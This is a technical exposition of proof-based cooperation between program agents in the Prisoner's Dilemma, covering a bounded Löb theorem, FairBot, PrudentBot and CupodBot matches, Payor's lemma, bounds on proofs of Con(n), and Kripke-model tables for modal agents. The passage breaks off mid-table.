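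- A proof that φ[k] holds for every k yields a proof for any particular k. The particular proof is longer by at most a fixed multiple of log k, because k has about log k binary digits. The usual notation for such an amount is O(log k).
- A proof of p → q and a proof of p together yield a proof of q, which needs only one more line.
- If φ has a proof of n symbols, PA can prove □_n φ by writing out that proof and checking each line. This second proof is longer. The proof expansion function E limits its length to E(n) symbols.

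The theorem has two conditions. First, for some computable function f and some number k₁, PA proves that □_f(k) φ[k] → φ[k] holds for all k above k₁. Second, f(k) must outgrow E(O(log k)), meaning that for every constant c, f(k) exceeds E(c log k) once k is large enough. If both conditions hold, then for some threshold k₂, PA proves that φ[k] holds for all k above k₂.

The derivation follows Löb's argument but puts a length limit on every □. It uses a second function, g(k), which outgrows every constant multiple of log k but is small enough that g(k) + E(g(k)) + O(log k) stays below f(k) for large k. When f(k) = k and E is linear or a fixed power, g(k) = (log k)² works.

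1. Construct a sentence ψ[k] that PA proves equivalent to □_g(k) ψ[k] → φ[k]. One proof covers every k, so the equivalence for a particular k takes O(log k) symbols.
2. Suppose that ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Adding the equivalence gives a proof of □_g(k) ψ[k] → φ[k] with g(k) + O(log k) symbols.
3. PA can also check the supposed proof of ψ[k]. This gives a proof of □_g(k) ψ[k] with at most E(g(k)) symbols.
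4. Joining the last two proofs gives a proof of φ[k] with at most g(k) + E(g(k)) + O(log k) symbols, which is less than f(k) for large k. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves □_g(k) ψ[k] → □_f(k) φ[k].
5. By the first condition, □_f(k) φ[k] implies φ[k]. PA therefore proves □_g(k) ψ[k] → φ[k], which is equivalent to ψ[k]. So a single proof of fixed length establishes ψ[k] for all large k.
6. For a particular k, that proof grows by O(log k) symbols. Its total length is less than g(k) once k is large, and PA can verify this, so PA proves □_g(k) ψ[k].
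7. From □_g(k) ψ[k] and □_g(k) ψ[k] → φ[k], PA concludes φ[k].

The limit g(k) must be at least the length of the proof of ψ[k], which grows with log k, and the work needed to verify a proof of length g(k) must not exceed f(k). Therefore f(k) must grow faster than E(O(log k)).

*A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019) is the journal version of the work, published under a new title. It again presents a bounded Löb theorem and a theorem on robust cooperation, and E can still be any increasing computable function. Critch and colleagues later restated the bounded theorem for a linear E. Their restatement requires only that f(k) exceed c log k for *some* positive constant c, and this condition is too weak. If f(k) is one hundredth of log k, no proof about k is short enough to count, because writing k takes more symbols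 than that. The first condition then holds trivially, even for a false statement such as k = k + 1. This is presumably a slip, and it does not affect their results about FairBot_k, where f(k) = k.

### What the theorem gives FairBot_k

For two copies of FairBot_k, the first condition follows from the source code, with f(k) = k. The second also holds, since k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k. PA therefore proves that the two copies cooperate for every k above some threshold. If PA is sound, they do cooperate for all such k.

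This general proof has some fixed length N. Applying it to a particular budget k takes at most N + c log k symbols, where c depends on how often k appears in the proof. Doubling the budget therefore adds only c symbols, and when k is large, the proof takes up a tiny part of the budget.

An exhaustive search stops at the first proof it finds. With 64 symbols in the language, it tries at most about 64^(N + c log k) strings, which equals 64^N × k^(6c). This number grows only as a power of k, but the factor 64^N is enormous.

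| FairBot_k against its copy, for large k | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Length of the shortest proof | N + c log k |
| Proof budget | k |
| Strings tried before the search finds a proof | about 64^N × k^(6c) |
| Strings tried by a search that fails | about 64^k |

The theorem does not depend on the order in which the programs search for proofs. Critch and colleagues note that if the programs tried the right proof first, both would cooperate within a fraction of a second. A FairBot with a huge budget can therefore finish almost at once, while one with a much smaller budget may take longer than the age of the universe.

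The function f is useful for agents that need a few extra lines of proof. Critch and colleagues describe an agent called CIMCIC, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Let φ[k] be "CIMCIC and FairBot both cooperate", and let f(k) be k/2. If φ[k] has a proof of at most k/2 symbols, a fixed number of extra symbols turns it into the proof that either agent is looking for. For large k, both proofs then fit within k symbols, so both agents cooperate. The theorem's first condition therefore holds, and the theorem shows that the two agents do cooperate.

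The same method works for programs that randomize. Critch and colleagues consider an agent that cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large budgets and q of at least one half, two such agents both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. With q = 0.9, that is at least 80% of the time. If the sources of randomness are independent, the lower bound rises to q², or 81%.

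### The threshold and the cost of checking a proof

The theorem shows that a threshold exists but does not give its value. Duclaux and colleagues do not calculate one either. Critch and colleagues list finding a general method for tracking proof lengths as an open problem. Such a method would let software output the value of k that each agent needs in a given match. Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper in 2021 saying that bounded versions of its results had not yet been proved.

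The threshold depends heavily on E. Critch estimated that E is linear because practical formal systems allow abbreviations and a computer can check their proofs in time proportional to their length. A proof that checks another proof would then be longer only by a constant factor. Hutter estimated that checking time grows with the square of the length, which suggests that E grows faster than linearly.

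Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption with a theorem. They fixed one formal system based on PA, without abbreviations, and proved that E(n) is at most a polynomial of degree 16. They wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and it took 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines in their formalization. A polynomial bound suffices for the theorem because k outgrows any power of log k, but it can greatly change the threshold.

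Suppose that the fixed proof of ψ[k] in the derivation takes 10,000 symbols, and ignore the O(log k) terms. The proof must fit within g(k), and g(k) + E(g(k)) must be at most k. If E(n) = 10n, g(k) can be k/12, so a budget of 120,000 symbols is enough. If E(n) = n^16, g(k) can be no larger than the sixteenth root of k, so the argument needs a budget of about 10^64 symbols.

The argument guarantees a proof at these budgets, but smaller budgets may be enough because there may be a shorter proof that the argument does not use. The exponent 16 is only an upper limit for one system, and the computation checking actually requires may grow much more slowly.

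### Opponents with different code and different budgets

In general, agents A and B may be different programs with different budget parameters, m and n. A statement about B's move has to identify B, which usually takes at least as many symbols as B's source code. In that case, a FairBot with a budget of 5,000 symbols cannot even state that a program of 10,000 symbols cooperates, so it defects.

Critch lets the budget grow with the length of the opponent's code. If the code has ℓ symbols, the agent searches proofs of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols, where G is an increasing function. An agent A_k is *G-fair* if PA proves that A_k cooperates with every opponent that can be proved, within this budget, to cooperate with A_k.

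FairBot is G-fair if it uses the larger budget. CooperateBot is also G-fair because it cooperates with everyone, so being G-fair does not protect an agent from exploitation. CliqueBot and PrudentBot are not G-fair, because each defects against CooperateBot even when it could easily prove that CooperateBot cooperates.

Critch's theorem covers any two G-fair agents A and B. Let f again be a function that outgrows E(O(log k)), and suppose G(ℓ) exceeds 6f(2^ℓ) for every ℓ. Then there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both above r.

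The proof applies the bounded theorem to the statement "A_m and B_n both cooperate". Adding a few lines to a proof of this statement gives a proof that A_m cooperates, or that B_n does. If both of these proofs fit within the agents' budgets, G-fairness makes both agents cooperate. A short enough proof of the statement therefore makes it true, as the theorem requires.

The condition on G ensures that the proofs fit within the budget. B_n's source code contains the number n, which takes about log n binary digits, so the code's length ℓ is at least log n and 2^ℓ is at least n. Therefore G(ℓ) exceeds 6f(n). This gives A_m enough room for the part of the proof that depends on n, and the term m in its budget covers the part that depends on m. The factor 6 leaves room for joining the parts.

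In his blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch describes the addition to the budget as "a small term adjusting for the size of its input". The term's size depends on E. If E is linear, f(k) only has to grow slightly faster than log k, and log k × log log k is fast enough. Then f(2^ℓ) is ℓ log ℓ, so G(ℓ) has to be a little more than 6ℓ log ℓ. That is about 800,000 symbols for an opponent with 10,000 symbols of code and 1.7 million for one with 20,000, so doubling the opponent's code slightly more than doubles the budget.

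An exhaustive search takes time exponential in the proof budget. Doubling the length of the opponent's code more than doubles the budget needed, so it more than squares the number of strings to try.

If we use the degree-16 polynomial for E instead, the budget G(ℓ) has to outgrow the sixteenth power of ℓ, so doubling the length of the opponent's code multiplies the budget by more than 65,000. Critch's conclusion that the budget needs to grow only slightly faster than the opponent's code therefore depends on his estimate that E is linear.

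The threshold r also depends on the two agents, because the full proof must include proofs that A and B are G-fair, and these can be long if the code is convoluted. So the theorem does not give a single value of k that is large enough for every G-fair opponent.

### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

James Payor found a lemma that can replace Löb's theorem for agents designed to use it: if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. Löb's theorem starts from □x → x instead. The proof of Payor's lemma is very short.

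1. PA proves x → (□x → x), because if x is true, then "if □x, then x" is true as well.
2. PA can apply this to provability. If x has a proof, so does □x → x. So PA proves □x → □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, PA proves □(□x → x) → x. Chaining this to the previous line gives □x → x.
4. PA has now proved □x → x, and by verifying that proof it also proves □(□x → x).
5. By the assumption again, PA concludes x.

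The proof does not construct a self-referential sentence ψ. It also avoids the step in Löb's argument that uses the fact, provable in PA, that any provable statement is provably provable. That step introduces E(g(k)) into the bounded version.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) applies Payor's lemma to an example with three agents. Let J be the statement that all three cooperate. In the simplest version, all three search for proofs in PA, and each cooperates if it finds a proof of □J → J. If PA proves □J → J, then all three searches succeed and J is true. PA proves this implication, □(□J → J) → J, from the agents' source code, so Payor's lemma gives a proof of J.

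Payor's lemma does not shorten the proof that two FairBots cooperate. FairBot's code makes □x → x provable in PA, but deriving the lemma's assumption from that is as hard as proving x. To benefit from the lemma, a designer has to write a different agent, which searches for a proof of □J → J instead of a proof that the others cooperate.

For such agents, Critch claims the new approach is "roughly 3x more efficient" in proof length or complexity. A proof cut from 300 symbols to 100 would still be far too long for an exhaustive search to find, but the reduction may help a prover that builds its proofs selectively.

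*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) followed Critch's post with five closely related ways to get cooperation. *Payor's Lemma*, a reference entry, says the lemma is also of interest because it may extend to agents that reason with probabilities, where Löb's theorem fails. *Comparing Payor & Löb* adds that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can depend on which of two trusted formal systems an agent uses. The choice of system also matters for Critch's agents, since one that searched PA+1 for the same statement about provability in PA would cooperate with DefectBot. PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent, so it can prove that PA does not prove the false statement J, which implies □J → J.

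A similar problem arises within PA itself when proofs have length limits. Suppose each agent searches for a proof of □_b J → J that has at most K symbols, where b is a second limit. Adding a little text to a b-symbol proof of J turns it into a proof of □_b J → J. So if K is slightly larger than b and large enough for the short general argument, the agents find the proof and cooperate. K does not have to meet any condition involving the function E.

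But a proof of □_b J → J does not guarantee that J is true. In a comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*, a reader points out that an agent will cooperate anyway if it can prove that J has no proof of at most b symbols. For example, if b is 5, PA can prove that J has no such proof because J itself is longer than 5 symbols. The statement □_b J → J is then trivially true, and the agent cooperates even with DefectBot.

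FairBot_k avoids this problem at any budget because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent does. Critch's agents avoid it only if b is so large that no proof of K symbols can show that J has no proof of b symbols. Since K must also be larger than b, their safety depends on the length of the shortest proof that a search fails.

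## Proving that the opponent's search will fail

Some programs make a move only because a search finds nothing, as FairBot does when it defects against DefectBot. To predict such a move, another agent needs a certificate of failure, a proof that the search will find nothing. One proof is enough to show that a search succeeds, but a certificate of failure has to rule out every proof the search could have found.

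### Why PrudentBot needs PA+1

PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot only if it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. Let δ be the false statement "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot defects against DefectBot exactly when PA does not prove δ, which is written ¬□δ. PrudentBot therefore needs a proof of ¬□δ, but PA has no such proof.

1. PA proves that δ is false, because DefectBot's code returns D whatever it reads.
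2. If PA also proved δ, PA would be inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent PA would prove every statement, including δ.
3. PA can carry out both of these steps, so it proves that ¬□δ is equivalent to "PA is consistent".
4. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it does not prove ¬□δ either.

PA+1 proves ¬□δ in a few lines, using its extra axiom.

FairBot still searches only in PA, where it must prove that PrudentBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues show that it can. PA does not prove ¬□δ, but it does prove that PA+1 proves ¬□δ, because PA can check the finite proof in PA+1. PA therefore proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. Löb's theorem then applies as it did for two FairBots. The argument also works for two PrudentBots, because PrudentBot defects against DefectBot when its search in PA fails.

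PrudentBot could cooperate with more opponents, without becoming less safe, if it used a system stronger than PA+1 to search for a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Even PA+1 cannot prove every search failure. For example, PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because its search in PA+1 fails, and Barasz and colleagues use PA+2 to prove this failure.

### A failed search without a certificate of the same length

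When a search with a budget of k symbols fails, PA can always prove this by checking every text of up to k symbols. With 64 symbols in the language, this proof covers more than 64^k texts, so it is far too long for another agent whose budget is also k. Duclaux and colleagues ask when a shorter proof fits within k symbols. In their games, all agents search the same formal system with the same budget, so no agent can switch to PA+1.

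A certificate does not always fit. One counterexample is a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof that it will defect and cooperates if it finds one.

```
AntiBot_k(X):   if PA proves "AntiBot_k(X) = D" within k symbols
                then return C
                else return D
```

Let φ be "AntiBot_k defects against AntiBot_k". If φ had a proof of at most k symbols, AntiBot_k would find it and cooperate, which would make φ false. PA is sound, so φ has no such proof. The search therefore fails, AntiBot_k defects, and φ is true.

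When a search with budget k fails, PA cannot always prove within k symbols which move the program makes as a result. AntiBot_k is a counterexample. Its search fails and it defects, but φ, the statement that it defects, has no proof within k symbols. This argument does not show how much longer a proof of φ must be, and it does not cover other programs.

### FairBot against CupodTrollBot

CUPOD is an agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues call it CupodBot, and they also define a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot.

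```
CupodTrollBot_k(X):   if PA proves "X is CupodBot_k" within k symbols
                      then return D
                      else return C
```

FairBot_k is a different program from CupodBot_k, so "FairBot_k is CupodBot_k" is false and has no proof of any length. CupodTrollBot_k therefore cooperates with FairBot_k at every budget. FairBot_k cooperates only if it can prove this within k symbols, and any such proof must show that CupodTrollBot_k's search fails. If the proof fits within k symbols, the outcome is (C, C) and each program gets 2. If it does not fit, the outcome is (D, C), so FairBot_k gets 3 and CupodTrollBot_k gets 0.

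CupodTrollBot_k could make the same moves by comparing its opponent's text with CupodBot_k's. FairBot_k would then cooperate once its budget was large enough for a record of the comparison. The match is hard to settle only because CupodTrollBot_k uses a proof search instead of this comparison.

FairBot_k's task is closely related to proving that PA has no short contradiction. If PA could prove a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols, a few more lines would prove "FairBot_k is CupodBot_k" within k symbols, because every statement follows from a contradiction. CupodTrollBot_k would then defect. A proof that CupodTrollBot_k cooperates therefore also rules out contradictions of that length. Let Con(n) be the statement "no PA proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". Duclaux and colleagues conclude that if FairBot_k finds its proof, PA proves Con(k − O(log k)) within k + O(log²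 k) symbols.

The converse nearly holds too. PA has a short refutation of "FairBot_k is CupodBot_k", so a proof of that statement within k symbols would give PA a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than k symbols. If PA can rule out contradictions of that length in a little under k symbols, FairBot_k has its certificate and cooperates. The outcome therefore depends on whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, this is an open question.

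The same question affects 9 of the 78 pairings in their library of twelve programs. They report those nine assuming that no certificate fits, then repeat their analysis assuming that one does.

One of the nine is CupodBot against CIMCIC, the agent that cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Critch and colleagues listed this match as an open problem, and had ruled out only the outcome in which CupodBot defects and CIMCIC cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show, for large budgets, what each of the remaining outcomes requires:

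- If CIMCIC finds its proof, both cooperate.
- If CIMCIC finds none and CupodBot proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect.
- If both searches fail, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

If either search succeeded, PA would have a proof of Con(n) with about n symbols, so the problem remains open.

### How long a proof of Con(n) has to be

PA proves Con(n) for every particular n, but not the single statement that Con(n) holds for all n. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) traces the question of proof length to Harvey Friedman. In 1979 Friedman showed that the shortest proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols, for some constant ε > 0, and asked whether a polynomial number of symbols is enough.

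The lower bound comes from a statement that amounts to "This statement has no proof of at most k symbols", such as AntiBot's φ. Suppose φ had a proof of at most k symbols. PA could check that proof in at most E(k) symbols, where E is the proof expansion function, and conclude that AntiBot_k cooperates. That contradicts φ, so PA would have a proof of a contradiction in roughly k + E(k) symbols. For n of about that size, Con(n) therefore implies φ, and PA has a short proof of this implication. Since every proof of φ is longer than k symbols, every proof of Con(n) must have at least nearly k symbols.

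The strength of this bound depends on E. If E were linear, the bound of nearly k symbols would be a fixed fraction of n. If E(k) were k^16, the limit that Duclaux and colleagues proved for their system, the bound would be only about n^(1/16). Pudlák obtained a lower bound proportional to n/log² n for a proof system with an extra rule, the C-rule. With this rule, a proof can name an object it has shown to exist instead of repeating the object's description.

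Pudlák also answered Friedman's question. The usual way to prove a theory consistent is to show that its axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth, so no proof can end in a contradiction. This requires a definition of truth that covers every formula. But a proof of at most n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, so a definition covering those formulas is enough. Pudlák showed that the argument then takes a polynomial number of symbols. The result covers PA, the standard set theory ZF and, according to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), "a large class of natural theories".

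Pudlák reduced the upper bound to a fixed multiple of n for some theories that have finitely many axioms and can describe finite sequences of their own objects. The proofs have to use the C-rule. This result does not cover PA, which has infinitely many axioms.

| Statement | Where the proof is written | Length of the shortest proof |
|---|---|---|
| PA has no contradiction within n symbols | PA | at least n^ε, at most polynomial in n |
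| A theory with finitely many axioms, of the kind just described, has none | the same theory with the C-rule | at least about n/log² n, at most a multiple of n |
| PA has none | PA+1 | about log n |
| PA+1 has none | PA | at most exponential in n, conjectured to exceed every polynomial |

The known bounds on the length of the shortest proof of Con(n) do not settle the outcome of FairBot_k's match with CupodTrollBot_k, because n lies between the lower bound, n^ε, and the polynomial upper bound. The sharper bounds, n/log² n and a multiple of n, do not settle it either, because n also lies between them. If the shortest proof has n/2 symbols, both programs cooperate, and if it has 2n symbols, FairBot_k defects.

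Pudlák also measures proofs differently from Duclaux and colleagues. He allows a proof to use one line in many later steps, whereas their proofs are trees, which must repeat a derivation each time they use its result. Pudlák warns that converting a proof into a tree can make it exponentially longer, so his polynomial bound does not automatically carry over to their system.

The certificate for AntiBot_k also has polynomial length by Pudlák's measure, because φ follows from Con(n) with n at most polynomial in k. The certificate is longer than k, but far shorter than a list of all the texts the search tries.

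### Whether a larger budget or a stronger system helps

Duclaux and colleagues give both programs the same budget, but Pudlák's bound also applies when the budgets differ. Suppose that FairBot has budget K and CupodTrollBot has a smaller budget k. FairBot needs a proof of Con(n) for n slightly above k, plus a few lines. If K exceeds a certain polynomial in k, the whole proof fits within FairBot's budget and both programs cooperate. K could still have to be much larger than k. If the proof of Con(n) took k² symbols, FairBot would need a budget of 10^12 against an opponent with a budget of one million.

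FairBot_K would not have to search for this certificate. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) describes an algorithm that writes proofs of Con(n) in polynomial time. A program could run this algorithm and then add the remaining lines.

A larger budget does not help FairBot prove that its own search will fail. DBot, from the library of Duclaux and colleagues, runs its opponent's code against DefectBot and then makes the opposite move. FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FairBot_k. To prove this, FairBot_k must certify within k symbols that its own search fails against DefectBot. That search has the same budget k, so raising k also makes the certificate longer.

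PrudentBot has a similar problem. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version with limited computation exists, and Duclaux and colleagues wrote one that runs both searches in the same system with budget k. If certificates of failure do not fit within the budget, then for large k it defects against all 14 programs they tested, including FairBot_k and itself. If they do fit, it cooperates with FairBot_k and with itself.

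Duclaux and colleagues remark that agents with budgets can move only to a larger budget, not to a stronger system. That is true in their games, but a designer could still let PrudentBot run its search about DefectBot in PA+1. Pudlák notes that a theory that proves another theory consistent can prove each Con(n) for it in about log n symbols, by inserting the number n into the general statement. A proof that FairBot_k's search fails would then easily fit within k for large k. FairBot_k could check such a short proof within its own budget, so the Parametric Bounded Löb theorem would lead both agents to cooperate.

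PrudentBot could also stay in one system, using a small budget k to prove that its opponent cooperates with it and a larger budget K to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Two such agents each need a certificate that a search with budget k fails, and this certificate fits within K if K is polynomially larger than k. Each must also prove, within k symbols, that the other will find its certificate. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* states that a weak theory of arithmetic can verify the algorithm's proofs for all n at once, so this step adds only about log k symbols to a fixed proof. If that result holds for PA and for the agents' measure of proof length, the two agents cooperate for large k.

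An opponent can make certificates much longer by searching a stronger system. Suppose CupodTrollBot_k searches PA+1 while FairBot still searches PA. FairBot then has to prove in PA that PA+1 has no contradiction of about k symbols. The only known proofs of this check every possible contradiction of that size, so their length is exponential in k. Pudlák conjectures that no polynomial-length proofs exist, and that the same holds if PA and PA+1 are replaced by any theory S and a stronger theory that proves S consistent.

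Pudlák's main reason for the conjecture is that short proofs for one strengthening of a theory would lead to short proofs for every later one. If every theory had polynomial-length proofs of Con(n) for the theory strengthened by its own consistency, PA would have them for PA+2, PA+3 and so on. Not every added axiom makes a theory strong enough for the conjecture to hold. Pudlák reports an unpublished theorem by Pavel Hrubeš that some true but unprovable axioms can be added to a theory without making these proofs longer than polynomial. Proving the conjecture would prove that P and NP differ, so nobody expects a proof soon.

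### Matches settled without a certificate

An outside observer who assumes that PA is sound can sometimes tell, without a certificate, that a search will fail. Critch and colleagues asked what happens when FairBot_k plays DIMCID, an agent that defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Duclaux and colleagues show that for large k, DIMCID defects against every opponent. If there is a proof that DIMCID defects, then the premise "DIMCID cooperates" is false and the implication holds trivially, so DIMCID finds a proof of the implication and defects. The bounded form of Löb's theorem then shows that DIMCID defects. Because PA is assumed sound, FairBot_k cannot find a proof that DIMCID cooperates, so both defect. The result also corrects Critch and colleagues' claim that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot.

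FairBot_k against CupodBot_k is harder, because each program's move depends on whether the other's search fails. Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot_k defects and CupodBot_k cooperates when k is large. Each program's code is the other's with C and D exchanged, but they rejected an argument from this symmetry because exchanging the letters in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker.

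Duclaux and colleagues removed this obstacle by building a proof system that treats the two moves alike. They added two symbols to PA, one for each move, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. They stated this axiom twice, once with the symbols in each order. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof, which is called transposition, then gives another valid proof of the same length. This works because the axioms of PA do not contain the symbols, the exchange turns each version of the new axiom into the other, and the rules of logic apply to both symbols equally.

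The proof system also needs program names that transposition can change. If a sentence referred to FairBot_k by a plain code number, transposition would leave the number unchanged, and the new sentence would still be about FairBot_k. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build the symbols for the moves into each program's name, so that transposition turns FairBot_k's name into CupodBot_k's.

The outcome now follows in three steps.

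1. FairBot_k searches for a proof of "CupodBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". CupodBot_k searches for a proof of "FairBot_k defects against CupodBot_k". Transposition turns each statement into the other, so the two searches succeed or fail together.
2. If both succeeded, FairBot_k would cooperate and CupodBot_k would defect. But no opponent can exploit FairBot_k, so this is impossible.
3. Both searches therefore fail. FairBot_k defects and gets 3, while CupodBot_k cooperates and gets 0.

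This holds for every k, including budgets too small for any useful proof. Neither program can prove the other's move within its budget, and we can show this without knowing the length of any certificate. The argument settles the open problem only for this proof system. In a system that treats the two moves differently, the proof of one move might be slightly shorter than the proof of the other, and soundness alone rules out only the outcome in which FairBot_k cooperates and CupodBot_k defects.

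The result also depends on equal budgets. Suppose FairBot has budget K, far larger than CupodBot's budget k. A proof within k symbols that FairBot_K defects would lead to an equally short proof of Con(n) for n just below K, which Friedman's lower bound rules out. CupodBot_k therefore finds no proof and cooperates. If K is large enough to hold a record of CupodBot_k's entire run, which covers more than 64^k strings, that record proves that CupodBot_k cooperates. FairBot_K then cooperates too, and its payoff falls from 3 to 2. If CupodBot has the far larger budget instead, the same argument with cooperation and defection swapped shows that both programs defect, which raises CupodBot's payoff from 0 to 1.

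## Settling matches between modal agents with Kripke semantics

When two programs have proof budgets, the outcome can depend on the exact length of a proof, which may be unknown. This problem does not arise for agents that search without a length limit and base their moves only on what PA proves about their opponents' moves. Barasz and colleagues call them modal agents. An observer can settle a match between two of them by writing each agent's rule as a short formula and filling in a small table of truth values. Arbital's *Modal combat* introduces these matches.

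### Modal agents

Let p stand for "the opponent cooperates with this agent" and q for "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot". FairBot's formula is □p. PrudentBot's second test requires a proof of ¬q in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, written ¬□false. If PA+1 proves a statement, PA proves that this axiom implies the statement, so the second test is □(¬□false → ¬q).

| Agent | Cooperates exactly when | Formula | Rank |
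|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always | true | 0 |
| DefectBot | never | false | 0 |
| FairBot | PA proves p | □p | 0 |
| CUPOD | PA does not prove ¬p | ¬□¬p | 0 |
| PrudentBot | PA proves p and PA+1 proves ¬q | □p and □(¬□false → ¬q) | 1 |
| TrollBot | PA proves q | □q | 1 |

A modal agent's formula can contain true, false, the usual connectives, □ and a few variables. One variable stands for the opponent's move against the agent itself. The others stand for the opponent's moves against simpler modal agents chosen by the designer, such as DefectBot. An agent that refers to no other agent has rank 0, and an agent of rank k can refer only to agents of lower rank. This prevents two agents from being defined in terms of each other.

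The formula must also be *fully modalized*, meaning every variable lies inside a □. The formulas □p and ¬□¬p meet this condition, but "p" and "p or □q" do not. A modal agent therefore responds only to what PA proves about its opponent's moves.

Without this condition, a match might not have a definite outcome. If each agent cooperates exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules. If one agent copies its opponent's move and the other does the opposite of its opponent's move, no outcome satisfies them. Barasz and colleagues find the same problem in earlier work by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, where strategies depend on the opponent's output and, in many interesting cases, have several consistent outcomes or none.

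### Why each match has exactly one solution

The proof that modal agents avoid this problem uses provability logic, or GL, which is named after Gödel and Löb. GL adds two axioms about □ to ordinary propositional logic. The first is □(A → B) → (□A → □B), meaning that if an implication and its premise are provable, so is its conclusion. The second is □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem in symbols. GL also has a rule that if it proves A, it proves □A. If GL proves a formula, PA proves every result of replacing the formula's variables with statements of arithmetic. Robert Solovay proved the converse, that if PA proves every such result, GL proves the formula.

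Suppose a formula φ(p) contains p only inside □. The fixed-point theorem states that the equation p ↔ φ(p) has a solution that does not contain p, and that GL proves any two solutions equivalent. Gödel's sentence, which amounts to "this sentence has no proof", satisfies p ↔ ¬□p. The solution without p is ¬□false, so Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent.

In a match between two FairBots, let a mean "the first cooperates" and b mean "the second cooperates". Their formulas are a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a. Substituting the second into the first gives a ↔ □□a, whose solution is "true". For any two modal agents X and Y, the same kind of substitution gives an equation for X's move in which that move appears only inside □. The equation may also contain moves against agents of lower rank, but one can solve those matches first.

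The solution is a closed formula, one with no variables. PA proves from the agents' definitions that X's actual move satisfies the equation. Since all solutions are equivalent, PA also proves that X's move is equivalent to the closed formula. The outcome therefore depends only on the agents' formulas, not on how their code is written.

Modal agents also treat two opponents alike if PA proves that the opponents make the same move against everyone. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it defects against a reworded copy of itself.

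Barasz and colleagues illustrate the point with JustBot, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot, recognizing it by its source code, can exploit JustBot. No modal agent can, because JustBot and FairBot make the same move against every opponent. A modal agent therefore makes the same move against both, and FairBot is never exploited.

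PrudentBot needs its reference to DefectBot because an agent can cooperate with FairBot and take advantage of CooperateBot only if it looks at its opponent's behavior toward some third agent. Suppose that an agent of rank 0, with formula φ(p), provably cooperates with FairBot. PA then proves that FairBot's condition for cooperating holds, so FairBot's move is equivalent to "true", as is CooperateBot's. The agent's formula therefore has the same value against both opponents, so the agent also cooperates with CooperateBot.

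### Filling in the table

Logicians often study GL through Kripke models, named after Saul Kripke. A Kripke model is a set of points, called worlds, at each of which every formula is true or false. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares their use to settling a question in propositional logic with a truth table instead of a proof. For closed formulas, it is enough to use worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with two rules:

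- The constants and connectives have their usual meanings at each world.
- □ψ is true at world n exactly when ψ is true at every world with a lower number.

World 0 has no lower worlds, so every formula that begins with □ is true there, even □false. At world 1, □false is false because "false" is not true at world 0.

In the procedure below, a boxed subformula is any part of an equation that consists of a □ and the formula it applies to.

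1. Write one equation for each move that the match depends on. This includes moves in matches with any third agents that the formulas mention.
2. At world 0, mark every boxed subformula true and work out the moves.
3. At the next world, keep □ψ true only if both □ψ and ψ were true at the previous world. Then work out the moves again.
4. Repeat the third step until no boxed subformula changes. In the last column, T means that the agent cooperates and F means that it defects.

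The agents' formulas are fully modalized, so the moves at a world depend only on the boxed subformulas. The procedure can therefore compute each move without using that same move as an input.

For two FairBots, the equations are a = □b and b = □a.

| FairBot against FairBot | World 0 | World 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = □b | T | T |
| b = □a | T | T |

Nothing changes between the two worlds, so both agents cooperate. They cooperate rather than defect because all boxed subformulas start out true and nothing in this match makes them false.

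DefectBot's equation is b = false, so FairBot's boxed subformula is true only at world 0.

| FairBot against DefectBot | World 0 | World 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = □b (FairBot) | T | F |
| b = false (DefectBot) | F | F |

Both agents defect. A boxed subformula that has become false never becomes true again, so the table can stop here.

PrudentBot's match with FairBot also depends on what FairBot does against DefectBot. Let d be "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot". By the previous table, d is equivalent to □false.

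| PrudentBot against FairBot | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = □false | T | F | F |
| □f | T | T | T |
| □(¬□false → ¬d) | T | T | T |
| p = □f and □(¬□false → ¬d) (PrudentBot) | T | T | T |
| f = □p (FairBot) | T | T | T |

Both cooperate. At world 0, d is true but ¬□false is false, so the implication in PrudentBot's second test still holds. If PrudentBot used PA for this test, the test would be □¬d, which is false from world 1 onward, so PrudentBot would defect both in this match and against its own copy.

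CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot, so its equation is c = true.

| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □false | T | F | F | F |
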